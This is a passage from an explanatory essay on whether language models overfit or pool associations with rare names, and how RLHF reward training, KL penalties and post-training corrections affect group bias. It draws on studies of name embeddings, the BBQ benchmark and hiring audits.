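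They then took two sets of names at a time and tried to predict each name's set from its profile. Accuracy was close to 100% for most comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. It was perfect for Black and white women's names that all had a single token. Within one group, profiles also distinguished names with different numbers of tokens. The profiles clustered only weakly by frequency. Results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, were similar but weaker.

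Names from one group evidently share a profile of word associations, which is consistent with pooling toward a group mean. This doesn't show how strong the pooling is, because each profile contains hundreds of words, and many small shared differences can add up to perfect classification by group even if each association varies widely from name to name.

### Common names with distorted associations

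Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord found in *You are grounded!* (2020) that some common names are among the most distorted, which suggests that scarce data is not the main problem. Donald was the 15th most common man's name in the 1990 US census. When the largest version of GPT-2 continued a sentence that began "A new report from CNN says that Donald", it gave "Trump" a probability of 99%. In a sentence introducing "my best friend, Donald", the probability was still 34%.

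The researchers also had models complete sentences such as "Donald is a" and scored the completions for negative sentiment. Donald scored 0.546 in the largest GPT-2, nearly three standard deviations above the average of 0.331. Other names had a different problem because they also refer to things other than people, such as the state of Virginia and Hurricane Irma.

These associations carried over to other tasks. Shwartz and colleagues gave question-answering models short passages about two people and swapped the names. The swap changed one large model's answers in 9.8% of cases on average, but in 34.6% of cases involving the name Hillary. Models trained on a task with many generic uses of names were much less sensitive to the swap, which suggests that ordinary examples can weaken the influence of a famous person.

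Donald Trump's name appeared in the news nearly three million times, so this isn't overfitting to a small sample in the usual sense. "Trump" is a good guess when predicting news text. But those mentions all refer to one man, so as evidence about other men named Donald, they have an effective sample size of about one.

Arabic provides a second exception. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) compiled 58,086 names of people, places, foods and other things associated with Arab or Western culture. They asked models to pick out the name from a short text, in Arabic and in English, and estimated each name's frequency from a large web collection. Models generally did best on Arab names that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. Accuracy was often lower for names that appeared fewer than ten times, as expected, but it also fell for names that appeared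 more than a million times, especially in Arabic.

Many of the most frequent names are also ordinary words, such as *makloube*, a rice dish whose name also means "flipped". For the most common Arab place names, the largest models answered correctly about 70% of the time when the name had another meaning, while most models scored close to 90% when it didn't. Accuracy also fell for names that look like common words in Persian, Urdu or other languages written in the Arabic script, though the drop was smaller for personal names.

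Performance was worst for names that are a single token, particularly those that are also ordinary words. Naous and Xu suggest that in those cases the model starts from the same vector for both the name and the word.

The English results support this explanation. In Arabic texts, Llama 3.3 70B found Arab women's names 63.4% of the time and Western women's names 77.4% of the time. In the English versions of the same texts, it found Arab women's names 99.9% of the time.

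These results don't directly show how models treat people with Arab names, because recognising a name is a different task from judging the person who has it. But they show that a string's frequency can be a poor measure of evidence about the name. If a word usually means something else, a million appearances may include only a few thousand mentions of the town or the dish.

### Scatter in newer models

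Research on newer models has mostly measured averages. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between two names. The order of the names had the largest effect, followed by gender, age, popularity and race, and the models generally favoured more popular and whiter names. By contrast, *Characterizing Bias* (2025) tested 352 Chinese names and found that most models' choices were not significantly related to how often a name appears in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Neither result is much evidence for or against overfitting, because a model could greatly favour some rare names and avoid others without changing the average.

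Some evidence suggests that newer models generalise about rare names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compared language models with BISG, a standard method for guessing a person's ethnicity from their surname and address. The models did better at every level of surname frequency, though their advantage was smaller for rare surnames. If they only recalled familiar names, that advantage should have disappeared for rare ones. The models probably use the spelling of an unfamiliar surname to relate it to others, as pooling would require. But the comparison only tested whether models could identify the group a name suggests. A model could do this correctly and still have erratic associations with the name.

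The closest thing to a measurement of scatter comes from a hiring study, *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), which had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, changing only the applicant's name. The study also ran each prompt twice with the same name to measure how much the output varies by chance. Changing the name altered the wording slightly more than a rerun did. The differences in how favourably the summaries presented applicants were concentrated in a few extreme cases, and no group had a consistent advantage. Overfitting would produce instability in both directions, but so could a model that reacts unpredictably to any small change in its input. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check whether the instability is greater for rare names, and whether the same name gets the same treatment across many résumés.

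Nobody seems to have published results for current models broken down by how often each name appears in the training data, so the claim that these models overfit rare names is still an inference. It is based mostly on the internal vectors of four models released in 2018 and 2019.

The measurement looks feasible with an open model such as OLMo 3, whose training text is public. Researchers could sort one group's names by how often they appear in that text and put each name into the same prompts. They could then calculate how much the answers vary between names at each frequency level, after subtracting the variation between reruns. With fifty names per level, each standard deviation would have a standard error of about 10%, which is small enough to distinguish the two theories because their predictions differ so much. Using the base model would exclude the effects of post-training.

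Researchers would need to count the different people with each name, not how often the name appears, or Donald would seem to have abundant evidence. They would also need to analyze single-token names separately from names split into several tokens. Scatter that increased as names became rarer would suggest overfitting, while scatter that decreased would probably mean the model was pooling. A model that ignored names altogether would also show little scatter among rare names, but equally little among frequent ones.

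## How to tell pooling from an override

If a model treats some names unfavourably, a developer can train it to treat them better. The trained model's answers may then be much like a statistician's pooled estimates, or the model may apply a fixed adjustment to whatever it learned in pretraining. A few improved answers are consistent with either. Telling them apart requires comparing answers across names, amounts of evidence and wordings.

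### Four tests

A correction that acts like pooling is weaker where the model has more data. To check for this, an auditor can count how many different people the training text mentions under each name, then measure how far post-training moves the model's output for that name. If the correction acts like pooling, an output that starts out extreme should move a lot when the name belongs to only a handful of people in the text, and the output should hardly move when the name belongs to thousands.

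Pooling also fades as information about the individual arrives. If a correction works by changing the shrinkage target, its effect on a prediction about one person is

change in prediction = (1 − w) × change in target

where w is the weight on that person's own record. Suppose a correction raises the target for a group of job applicants by 4 points. An applicant with no record gains 4 points, one whose record has a weight of 0.5 gains 2, and one whose record has a weight of 0.9 gains 0.4. An override adds 4 points for all three. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give an everyday version: an assistant may suggest a recipe with animal products by default, but should switch once it learns that the user is vegan.

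Rewording a question without changing its meaning shouldn't change the correction. A shrinkage estimate depends on the data and the target, and neither changes when a recruiter writes "assess this applicant" instead of "how strong is this candidate?" A model can give different answers about who will get a job and who should get it and still pass this test, because those are different questions. Models also react to wording for reasons unrelated to names, so the auditor should compare the gap between names across wordings, not the raw scores.

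Finally, somebody should be able to state the shrinkage target and justify it. Invented names help to reveal the target, because a model with no data about a name has to fall back on something. The model's behaviour can't justify the target, so the developer has to explain which people or names the average covers and why they are similar enough to pool.

The table compares partial pooling with two other rules for the two names from the earlier example. One rule sets every name's unfavourable rate to the overall average of 10%, and the other moves every estimate halfway to 10%. Typical errors, in percentage points, are in brackets.

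| | Rare name (4 mentions) | Frequent name (900 mentions) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 50% (15.0) | 20% (1.0) |
| Partial pooling | 11.5% (2.9) | 19% (0.9) |
| Every name set to 10% | 10% (3.0) | 10% (3.0) |
| Every name moved halfway | 30% (7.6) | 15% (1.6) |

For the rare name, setting the rate to 10% gives almost the same answer as partial pooling. For the frequent name, it ignores 900 mentions and more than triples the typical error. An audit of only rare names would therefore miss the difference. The 10% rule also gives the same answer under every wording, and its target is a reasonable average, so passing those two tests is weak evidence of pooling. The halfway rule uses each name's data, but with a fixed weight that is far too high for the rare name and too low for the frequent one.

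A correction can fail the data test and still be right. Suppose outside evidence shows that crime reporting adds 5 points to every name's unfavourable rate. Subtracting 5 points from every name's rate is then correct, and the adjustment shouldn't weaken for frequent names, because extra mentions of the same kind don't reduce the slant. This correction isn't pooling, and it depends entirely on the outside measurement. It should still matter less when the model has good information about a particular person.

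### Reward training and the base model

The standard mathematics of post-training looks a lot like shrinkage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

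The developers then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, base model)

The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / base probability) over the new model's answers. It measures how far the new model has moved from the base model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. In practice the base model has often already been through supervised fine-tuning, but the mathematics is the same.

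The best possible model under this objective gives each answer y the probability

new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Substituting this formula turns the objective into β × log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and the distribution in the formula. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

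Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, and the exponential of the scaled reward r/β plays the part of the evidence. With only two answers, the formula becomes

new odds = base odds × exp(reward gap / β)

which has the same form as multiplying prior odds by a likelihood ratio. This reading explains why the penalty matters. Without it, the best model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the rewards described human preferences perfectly.

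Reward training pulls the model toward a prior, but that prior is the base model's output probabilities for the same prompt, including the name. Empirical Bayes would estimate the prior for a rare name from many other names, whereas this prior comes from pretraining and includes any noise the model picked up about the name.

Suppose the base model has overfit and gives unfavourable continuations 50% of the time for the rare name and 20% for the frequent one. Raters dislike unfavourable text, and the reward doesn't depend on the name, so every unfavourable continuation has a scaled reward 1 point lower than a favourable one. That multiplies the odds of an unfavourable continuation by 0.37 for both names. The rates fall to 27% and 8%, but the rare name's odds are still four times the frequent name's. Partial pooling would have put the rare name's rate below the frequent name's.

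Only a reward that depends on the name can change the relative odds of two names. The correction depends on how raters reacted to names and what the reward model learned from those reactions.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that this problem remains even with a perfect reward model. Suppose the base model chooses answer A over B 90% of the time, while 51% of raters prefer B. The trained model still chooses A about 90% of the time with β = 1, but only 14% of the time with β = 0.01. Only β differs between the two cases, so the developer's choice of β determines whether the raters' opinions or the base model prevails.

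### Twenty comparisons or twenty thousand

The Bayesian reading breaks down because the formula doesn't account for the amount of evidence. Suppose the base odds for an answer are 60 to 40 and the scaled reward gap in its favour is 3. The new odds are 1.5 × e³, or about 30 to 1, so the model gives that answer about 97% of the time. The result is the same whether the reward is based on 20 comparisons or 20,000.

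With β = 0.1, a scaled gap of 3 is a reward gap of 0.3, which means about 57% of raters prefer the answer. With 20 comparisons, the standard error of that share is 11 percentage points, so most raters could easily prefer the other answer. With 20,000, it is about a third of a point.

Korbak and colleagues take the reward as given and ask how the model should change in response to it, though they acknowledge that any reward model is an imperfect proxy. A statistician would also ask how well the ratings support the reward. If true gaps between answers vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the pooling weight for a gap estimated from 20 comparisons is about 0.31. Multiplying the estimated gap by that weight before training would give the answer a probability of 79% instead of 97%.

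Ordinary reward models give each answer a single number, with no measure of uncertainty. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) propose replacing that number with a distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the distribution is normal, averaging over the uncertainty in the Bayesian formula gives an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β). Uncertainty then raises the reward, because the exponential gives more weight to the possibility that the answer is excellent than that it is poor. Hahami and colleagues recommend the pessimistic version, μ − σ²/(2β), to stop models from exploiting errors in the reward.

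The table applies each approach to the same example, assuming that all the uncertainty is about the favoured answer.

| Treatment of the reward | 20 comparisons | 20,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard single number | 97% | 97% |
| Gap shrunk toward zero | 79% | 97% |
| Averaged over uncertainty | over 99.99% | 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0.1% | 97% |

Every method except the standard one responds to the amount of evidence. When there is little evidence, only shrinkage moves the answer back toward the base model's 60%, while pessimism moves it far past 60%. Pessimism is a sensible precaution against a model exploiting errors in the reward, but it could hurt small groups. If raters have seen few answers written in some dialect, a pessimistic reward would score those answers lower just because they are unfamiliar. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous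 Human Feedback* (2025) applies a similar precaution to choosing the best of several candidate answers, which normally also ignores uncertainty.

All these figures describe the optimum, which real training may not reach. Developers often stop early, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) casts doubt on whether the formal Bayesian result holds in that case. It also cites evidence that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen distance from the base model. With either method, the developer sets one limit for the whole model rather than a separate limit for each name based on its data.

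### Majorities and confident raters

Pooling gives less extreme estimates than the raw data. Reward training usually does the opposite. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show this by substituting the raters' preferences into the formula. If a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, then

new odds = base odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

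Developers reportedly set β between 0.01 and 0.1 in most cases, so the exponent, 1/β, is between 10 and 100. With even base odds and β = 0.1, an answer that 80% of raters prefer appears 99.9999% of the time. An answer that 51% prefer appears 60% of the time with β = 0.1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.01. Shrinkage toward an even split multiplies the log odds of the raters' preference by a weight between 0 and 1, while this objective multiplies them by at least 10 at these values of β.

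GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to the training objective. When the KL penalty is weak, the model that best satisfies the objective concentrates on one kind of answer, so a better training algorithm would only produce that result more reliably. Equal rewards don't guarantee variety either, because they leave the base model's odds between two answers unchanged, and those odds may already be lopsided.

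This amplification is reasonable when the task calls for one good answer. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time. Much of that disagreement is probably random error, and following the majority helps remove it. But the exponent doesn't depend on the number of raters or on why they disagreed, so it has the same effect on a careless click as on a considered minority view.

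Slocum and colleagues propose separating the part of the penalty that keeps answers varied from the part that keeps them close to the base model. Developers could then reproduce the raters' proportions, although in practice a setting between that and the standard one worked best. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty so that the model's preferences match the reward model's. Their first version made a small model produce gibberish, so they restricted the matching to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. The restricted version reduced the mismatch by 29% in one model and 41% in another. Matching the raters' proportions removes the amplification but isn't partial pooling, because a split among ten raters has the same effect as the same split among ten thousand.

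The reward can also misrepresent the raters. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that when raters have different preferences, standard reward learning weights each rater by the variance of their choices. The variance of a yes-or-no choice is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a rater who is torn between two answers and about 0.01 for one who picks the same answer 99% of the time. The second rater's preferences therefore get about a twenty-fifth as much weight as the first's.

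In one of their examples, 70% of people slightly prefer an option, by 1 unit, and the other 30% strongly dislike it. If the dislike is 10 units, the option leaves people 2.3 units worse off on average. But it wins about 51% of comparisons, because a choice between two answers doesn't record how much someone cares. The reward model therefore scores the option slightly higher. If the base model was equally likely to choose either answer and β = 0.01, the trained model would choose the option 99% of the time.

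The sign estimator changes the loss function so that only the direction of the majority matters. In simulations with raters modelled on real people, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. Its guarantee assumes that preferences are spread symmetrically around their average. This excludes the 70–30 example, where the majority of choices still points the wrong way.

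More data of the same kind doesn't always help. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* for the case where each person makes only one comparison. In a rough version of their construction, a fifth of users value one answer at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value that answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. If the probability of a choice depends on five times the difference in value, the minority picks its answer over another 99% of the time, and the majority picks it 38% of the time. Every comparison then comes out at about 50–50, so no method can identify the answer the minority needs, even though its average value is 0.2 and the others' is 0.08.

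This loss of information is closer to bias than to noise, since it would remain even with a million raters. Asking people how strongly they feel, or collecting several comparisons from each person and keeping them linked, would provide some of the missing information.

### Pooling inside the reward model

Reward models use the same parameters for every prompt and usually start from a pretrained language model, so thousands of comparisons about other people help determine how the model scores answers about a rare group with only 20. Developers also stop training early or add penalties to prevent overfitting. On this view, partial pooling has already happened before the reward enters the formula, and a large gap based on 20 comparisons would seldom arise. The comparison between 20 and 20,000 ratings leaves out this pooling because it treats the reward gap as though someone had calculated it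 separately for each pair of answers.

Kapatsinski's GPT-2 experiment showed that shared parameters and gradual learning can produce something like partial pooling without any explicit formula. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) shares data across groups deliberately. A reward model trained only on a minority's few comparisons can be very inaccurate, so the method learns which features of an answer matter from everyone's comparisons, but still estimates each group's preferences separately.

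*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the learned reward model as an important source of regularisation. Direct preference optimization lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. If a pair of answers has been compared only once, the observed preference is unanimous, and the reward gap that fits it best is infinite. Training can then push the model toward always giving the same answer, however strong the penalty. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a penalty to the reward model, which keeps its predicted preferences from reaching 100%.

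But sharing parameters across prompts is different from partial pooling across people. The standard model pools raters completely. It assumes that they all share one set of preferences, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes in its review of the statistical issues. *PEBS* (2026) objects that this fits an average rater who matches no actual person, and instead gives each rater's own data the usual pooling weight. Under complete pooling, a minority's preferences disappear into the average even when the minority has supplied plenty of data.

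The contrary view is probably right that thin evidence leads to smaller reward gaps. How much smaller depends on choices that developers make for the whole dataset, such as when to stop training. Any remaining error in the reward gap is then divided by β and exponentiated, so with β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of 2.7.

Researchers could measure the pooling directly by training copies of one reward model with 20, 200 and 20,000 comparisons about the same group, keeping everything else fixed, and recording how the reward gap changes. To pass the data test, the gap should grow toward its final value as comparisons accumulate, and grow more slowly when groups really are alike.

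### Overrides as policy

Some corrections are meant to apply regardless of the evidence. The *Manhart* ruling, for instance, barred employers from using an accurate group average to set pension contributions. An employer could also decide that its software must not use an applicant's name in any assessment. That rule should apply just as strictly however much data the model has on the name.

Korbak and colleagues describe how to express an absolute rule mathematically. If an assistant must never swear, the developer can set the probability of every answer containing a curse to zero and rescale the rest. The allowed answers keep the same odds relative to one another, so the rule only removes the forbidden ones. This is an override, and it is easy to inspect because a reader can see what it forbids and check whether the model complies.

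A declared constraint of this sort differs from an unexplained override even when both produce the same outputs. Suppose a model gives every name an unfavourable rate of 10%. If the developer has said that names must make no difference, critics can dispute the policy, and users know not to read the 10% as an estimate. If the figure is a by-product of training examples that nobody examined, users can't tell whether it reflects evidence, a norm or an accident. The growing share of women in OLMo 3's stories is hard to judge for the same reason.

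Declaring a constraint also lets us measure how much error it adds. In the name example, treating all names alike adds 0.1 points to the typical error for the rare name and 2.1 points for the frequent one. An employer may gladly accept this, since it has little legitimate use for the rate. But a researcher who asks how newspapers write about different names needs the real figures, and the same constraint would give a false answer. A rule about decisions therefore shouldn't be applied to questions of fact.

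Dierking and colleagues offer a way to build a declared target into reward training. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear in answers to questions on which people reasonably disagree, and training penalises departures from that distribution. If the new penalty has strength λ, the log odds of the best model are a weighted average of those under ordinary reward training and those of the declared target, with weight

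weight on the declared target = λ / (λ + β)

Suppose ordinary training would give one of two perspectives 97% of the answers, and the target is an even split. Equal penalties for departing from either split reduce that perspective's share to about 85%. The expression resembles the pooling weight, but the developer chooses both numbers in it, whereas a statistician estimates the variances in the pooling weight from data. The correction therefore passes the test of having a stated target but fails the data test.

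A model with a declared default should still be able to depart from it when given relevant information about the person, but training can damage that ability. When Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism over collectivism, the models increasingly failed to answer from the other side even when told to. In Llama 3.1, the ability fell almost to zero. Further training on recognising which answer matched which view restored it to over 90% and largely preserved the trained default. The study tested instructions to adopt a viewpoint rather than evidence about an applicant, but the result suggests that developers can set a firm default and keep the model able to depart from it.

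## How post-trained models treat groups

An audit of a released model can't show whether its behaviour comes from pretraining or post-training. When the developer also publishes the base model, comparing the two gives a better idea of what post-training changed. But base models often answer test questions haphazardly because they haven't been trained to follow instructions. This guessing dilutes any bias in their answers, so post-training can appear to create a bias that the base model already had.

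### Stated and implied race

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested both versions of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, with prompts about racial stereotypes. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked the model to pair the words itself. An unbiased model would reject the explicit statements, scoring 0%, and pair the words at random, scoring 50%.

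| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the explicit stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The implicit score also depended on how the prompt signalled race. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model's score fell to 38.5%. When they made clear that the words were colours, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as without the clarification.

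Sun and colleagues concluded that post-training makes the model less likely to read "black" and "white" as racial terms, so its safeguards against racial bias don't take effect. They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B by taking the vectors it produced for the two words in the pairing prompts and inserting them into a new question, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Their score is the rise in the probability of "color" minus the rise in the probability of "race". The post-trained model scored 0.188 for the two words, compared with 0.189 for words that clearly meant colours and −0.345 for names. The base model scored −0.022, so the two readings were about equally strong.

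Making the model more aware of race reduced its measured bias. The researchers replaced the post-trained 8B model's internal vectors for "black" and "white" with vectors taken from the phrase "Race: black and white". This lowered the implicit score from 97.3% to 71.2%, and it worked best in the model's early layers. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as racial lowered the score further, to 42.4%.

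The two words are ambiguous, which limits what these numbers show. English uses the colour black in many negative expressions, such as "black mood", that have nothing to do with race. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for judging offence, but the 91.4% may mostly describe how the model treats a colour. The result for names is a better guide to how it treats people, and in that test the model paired the negative words with white names more often than with Black ones.

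Guessing may also account for part of the rise from 64.1%. A base model with the same tendency as the post-trained one would score about 64% if it followed the task on only a third of the prompts and guessed on the rest. The internal analysis is evidence that more than guessing changed, but it was done on the 8B model. After post-training, that model still agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes, so its safeguards were much weaker than those of the 70B model.

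The results suggest a correction that depends on whether the model recognises a prompt as being about race, which resembles an override more than pooling. If post-training had changed the model's estimate for a group, the change should carry over to every signal of membership, in proportion to how strongly the signal indicates the group. However, replacing "black" with "DeShawn" also changes what the question means, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

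In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) used pairs of tweets that say the same thing in African American English and in Standard American English. They put each tweet into a prompt such as "He says … He is" and measured how likely Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were to continue with various personality traits and occupations. They then trained both models on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness and repeated the measurement.

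The base version of Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. This pattern remained after three training methods, three passes over the data, and a change of preference dataset. Associations with explicit racial terms changed more. Part of that difference may be noise, since there are thousands of tweets for testing dialect but only a few racial terms.

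Training on preference data translated into African American English didn't remove the pattern either. Supervised fine-tuning before preference training made the associations harder to change. For traits in matched tweets, the average shift was 0.053 on a logarithmic scale with this step and 0.175 without it.

None of the preference data was designed to change dialect associations, so the experiment doesn't show that post-training can't change them. Dialect also signals informality, age and class, not only race. But the difference between explicit terms and dialect is similar to what Sun and colleagues found, and it appears with a signal that isn't also the name of a colour.

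### Following instructions from the other side

One-sided training can also stop a model from following instructions to answer from the other side, as Dierking and colleagues showed. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. They trained separate copies of a model toward each side of six value dimensions, using roughly 220 to 250 questions per dimension. They then tested the copies on new questions, with and without an instruction to answer from one side. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1.

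| | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions toward both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After only 48 training steps, the share of questions on which the model followed both instructions had dropped to 27%. The drop extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training.

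A model may fail to follow an instruction because it cannot recognise the answer the instruction calls for, or it may recognise that answer and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues tested recognition separately and found that when models failed to follow an instruction, they usually failed to recognise the answer too. The prompts used in recognition training (last column) never told the model to adopt a view, but they were worded much like the instructions, which may have helped the recovery.

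The model could still express the other side's views to some extent. When the researchers removed the answer options and asked for a response in the model's own words, the loss was much milder than in multiple choice, where the model almost never chose that side's answer. On a scale where 7 means following the instruction fully and 4 means ignoring it, responses to instructions against the trained side fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Part of the damage therefore seems to be a habit of picking one option, which the training had rewarded.

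The researchers also replaced the cultural questions with survey items on which two groups hold opposing majority views, such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Even before training, the model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the questions and recognised both groups' answers on only 13%. Guessing each group's answer at random would get both right 25% of the time, so the model often matched the same answer to both groups. After one-sided training, its instruction-following score fell from 46% to 31% while recognition rose to 33%, so failed recognition can't explain the decline in this case. Further training on recognition raised both figures to about 65%.

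Another experiment tested how disagreement among raters affects reward training. When 25% of the preference labels favoured the other side and regularisation toward the base model was very weak, the trained side still became the default on 93% of questions, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous. The reward model had evidently pooled the labels across questions and treated the minority labels as noise. With 45% of the labels favouring the other side, the reward gaps were much smaller and the figure fell to 70%. The strength of the default therefore depended on how evenly the labels were split, but the experiment didn't vary the number of labels, as a test for partial pooling would require.

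### Questions with and without enough evidence

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, tests whether information about a person displaces a stereotype. Each item has an ambiguous and a disambiguated form. The ambiguous form might describe a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi on a phone and ask who was struggling with the app. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The disambiguated form adds a sentence that answers the question, sometimes in line with the stereotype and sometimes against it.

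In shrinkage terms, the ambiguous form of the question provides no data about the individual, so the weight on the individual's data is 0. A statistician who had to guess would use the group average and name the grandfather. BBQ counts that guess as wrong, so the benchmark enforces a norm against judging people by their group. In the disambiguated form, the weight on the individual's data is 1, so the statistician would give the answer BBQ counts as correct.

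A model that always answered "unknown" would be a pure case of override, getting every ambiguous question right and every disambiguated one wrong. A single bias score could make such a model look excellent, so researchers need to report accuracy on the two kinds of question separately.

Sun and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B on 1,080 BBQ questions about Black and white people. The best version lowered the share of biased answers from 46.5% to 26.4%. But when the researchers fine-tuned all the layers or only the late ones, the model gave no clear answer in about 17% of responses, even where the text contained enough information. That rate was 0.7% for the original model and 3.7% when they fine-tuned only the early layers.

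Developers still use the benchmark. Anthropic includes it in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the document that describes the model's safety tests. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that both models perform similarly to earlier ones on a wider set of prompts covering bias and integrity.

Even perfect BBQ scores would leave much of the context test unanswered, because the benchmark covers only pooling weights of 0 and 1. Most real evidence about people calls for a weight in between. A CV, for example, is only partial evidence of how well an applicant will do a job.

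### Hiring audits

Hiring audits of language models have found preferences in opposite directions. Nghiem and colleagues cite several in which models ranked applicants with white-sounding names above those with Black-sounding names, but Vohra and Ravikiran's replication found no significant differences in any of its 36 comparisons. In 2024, Armstrong and colleagues found discrimination against women, and another team found the reverse. The audits used different models, names and tasks, so it is hard to tell which of these differences caused the disagreement.

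Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, avoided some of this problem by running one experiment on ten open models from different developers, each in its base and post-trained version. They generated job adverts and applicants for 76 occupations from data on real vacancies and careers. In each trial, the model chose which of two applicants to interview. They varied one applicant's name to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and the graduation date to suggest someone under 35 or over 45. They ran 121,600 trials per model version and alternated the order of the two applicants.

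The post-trained models tended to favour Black, female and younger applicants. Only the age preference changed consistently with post-training. Older applicants' callback rate fell by 3.6 percentage points relative to the base models, and it fell in eight of the ten models. Individual models varied widely. The age gap went from zero to 10 points against older applicants in IBM's Granite 4, but moved 1.7 points in their favour in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

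For race, the average shift was about 1.5 points toward Black applicants, but two models produced nearly all of it. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 favoured white applicants by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and post-training almost eliminated both gaps. This is compatible with moving each gap toward a target, which would change larger gaps more. But a rule that sets every gap near zero, whether or not the gap reflects any evidence, would have the same effect.

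The table summarises the other main results. Bone and colleagues count an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models call that person back less than half the time.

| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in callbacks explained by qualifications | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation explained by race, gender and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Applicants excluded by nearly all models | 5.6% | 17.3% |
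| Range of exclusion rates across eight groups | 2.9–8.3% | 12.2–21.7% |

Post-trained models relied more on qualifications, as an employer would want, but the share explained by race, gender and age did not fall. Under the formula for statistical discrimination, it should have fallen, because more weight on the individual's record means less weight on the group.

The design can't fully rule out an innocent explanation for the age result. Changing only the graduation date may suggest that the older applicant took longer to reach the same position, and a model could treat that as information about the person instead of the age group. Doing so would still disadvantage people who entered the occupation late or took time out to raise children. The researchers examined intermediate versions of OLMo and traced the increase in age bias to supervised fine-tuning, the stage that also most improved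 the use of qualifications.

The rise in exclusion matters because errors that repeat across employers are harder to escape than random ones. If ten models each decided by an independent coin flip, about 1% of applicants would fail with at least nine of them. Most of the rise to 17.3% probably came from the models agreeing about who was better qualified. Age also contributed, with exclusion rates of 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. After post-training, the gap between the highest and lowest group rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, which supports Bone and colleagues' description of inequality between groups as worse, but the ratio of those rates fell from about 2.9 to 1.8.

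None of this shows whether a stronger record shrinks the demographic gap for an individual applicant. The main regression estimates one average gap per model and adjusts for qualifications separately. Adding a term to the regression could let the gap vary with the applicant's qualifications, and the prompts and code needed to estimate it are public.

Such an analysis would have to account for the fact that probabilities can't exceed 100%. Suppose an override multiplies one group's odds of a callback by 1.5, whatever the applicant's record. An applicant with a 50% chance rises to 60%, while one with a 95% chance rises only to 96.6%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 1.6 even though the adjustment is the same. A shrinking gap could be evidence of pooling only if the odds ratio between groups also moved closer to 1.

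Researchers could also use the same data to test whether post-training moves rare names further, because the lists have 500 names for each combination of race and gender, and the training text for one of the ten models, OLMo 3, is public.

Nghiem and colleagues studied résumé summaries, each with three factual sentences and one assessing how well the applicant fitted the job. The factual sentences mostly stayed accurate whatever the name. Average sentiment differed by no more than 0.01 between groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. The assessment was less stable, and when a language model made hiring decisions from the summaries, changing the name could change the decision in either direction.

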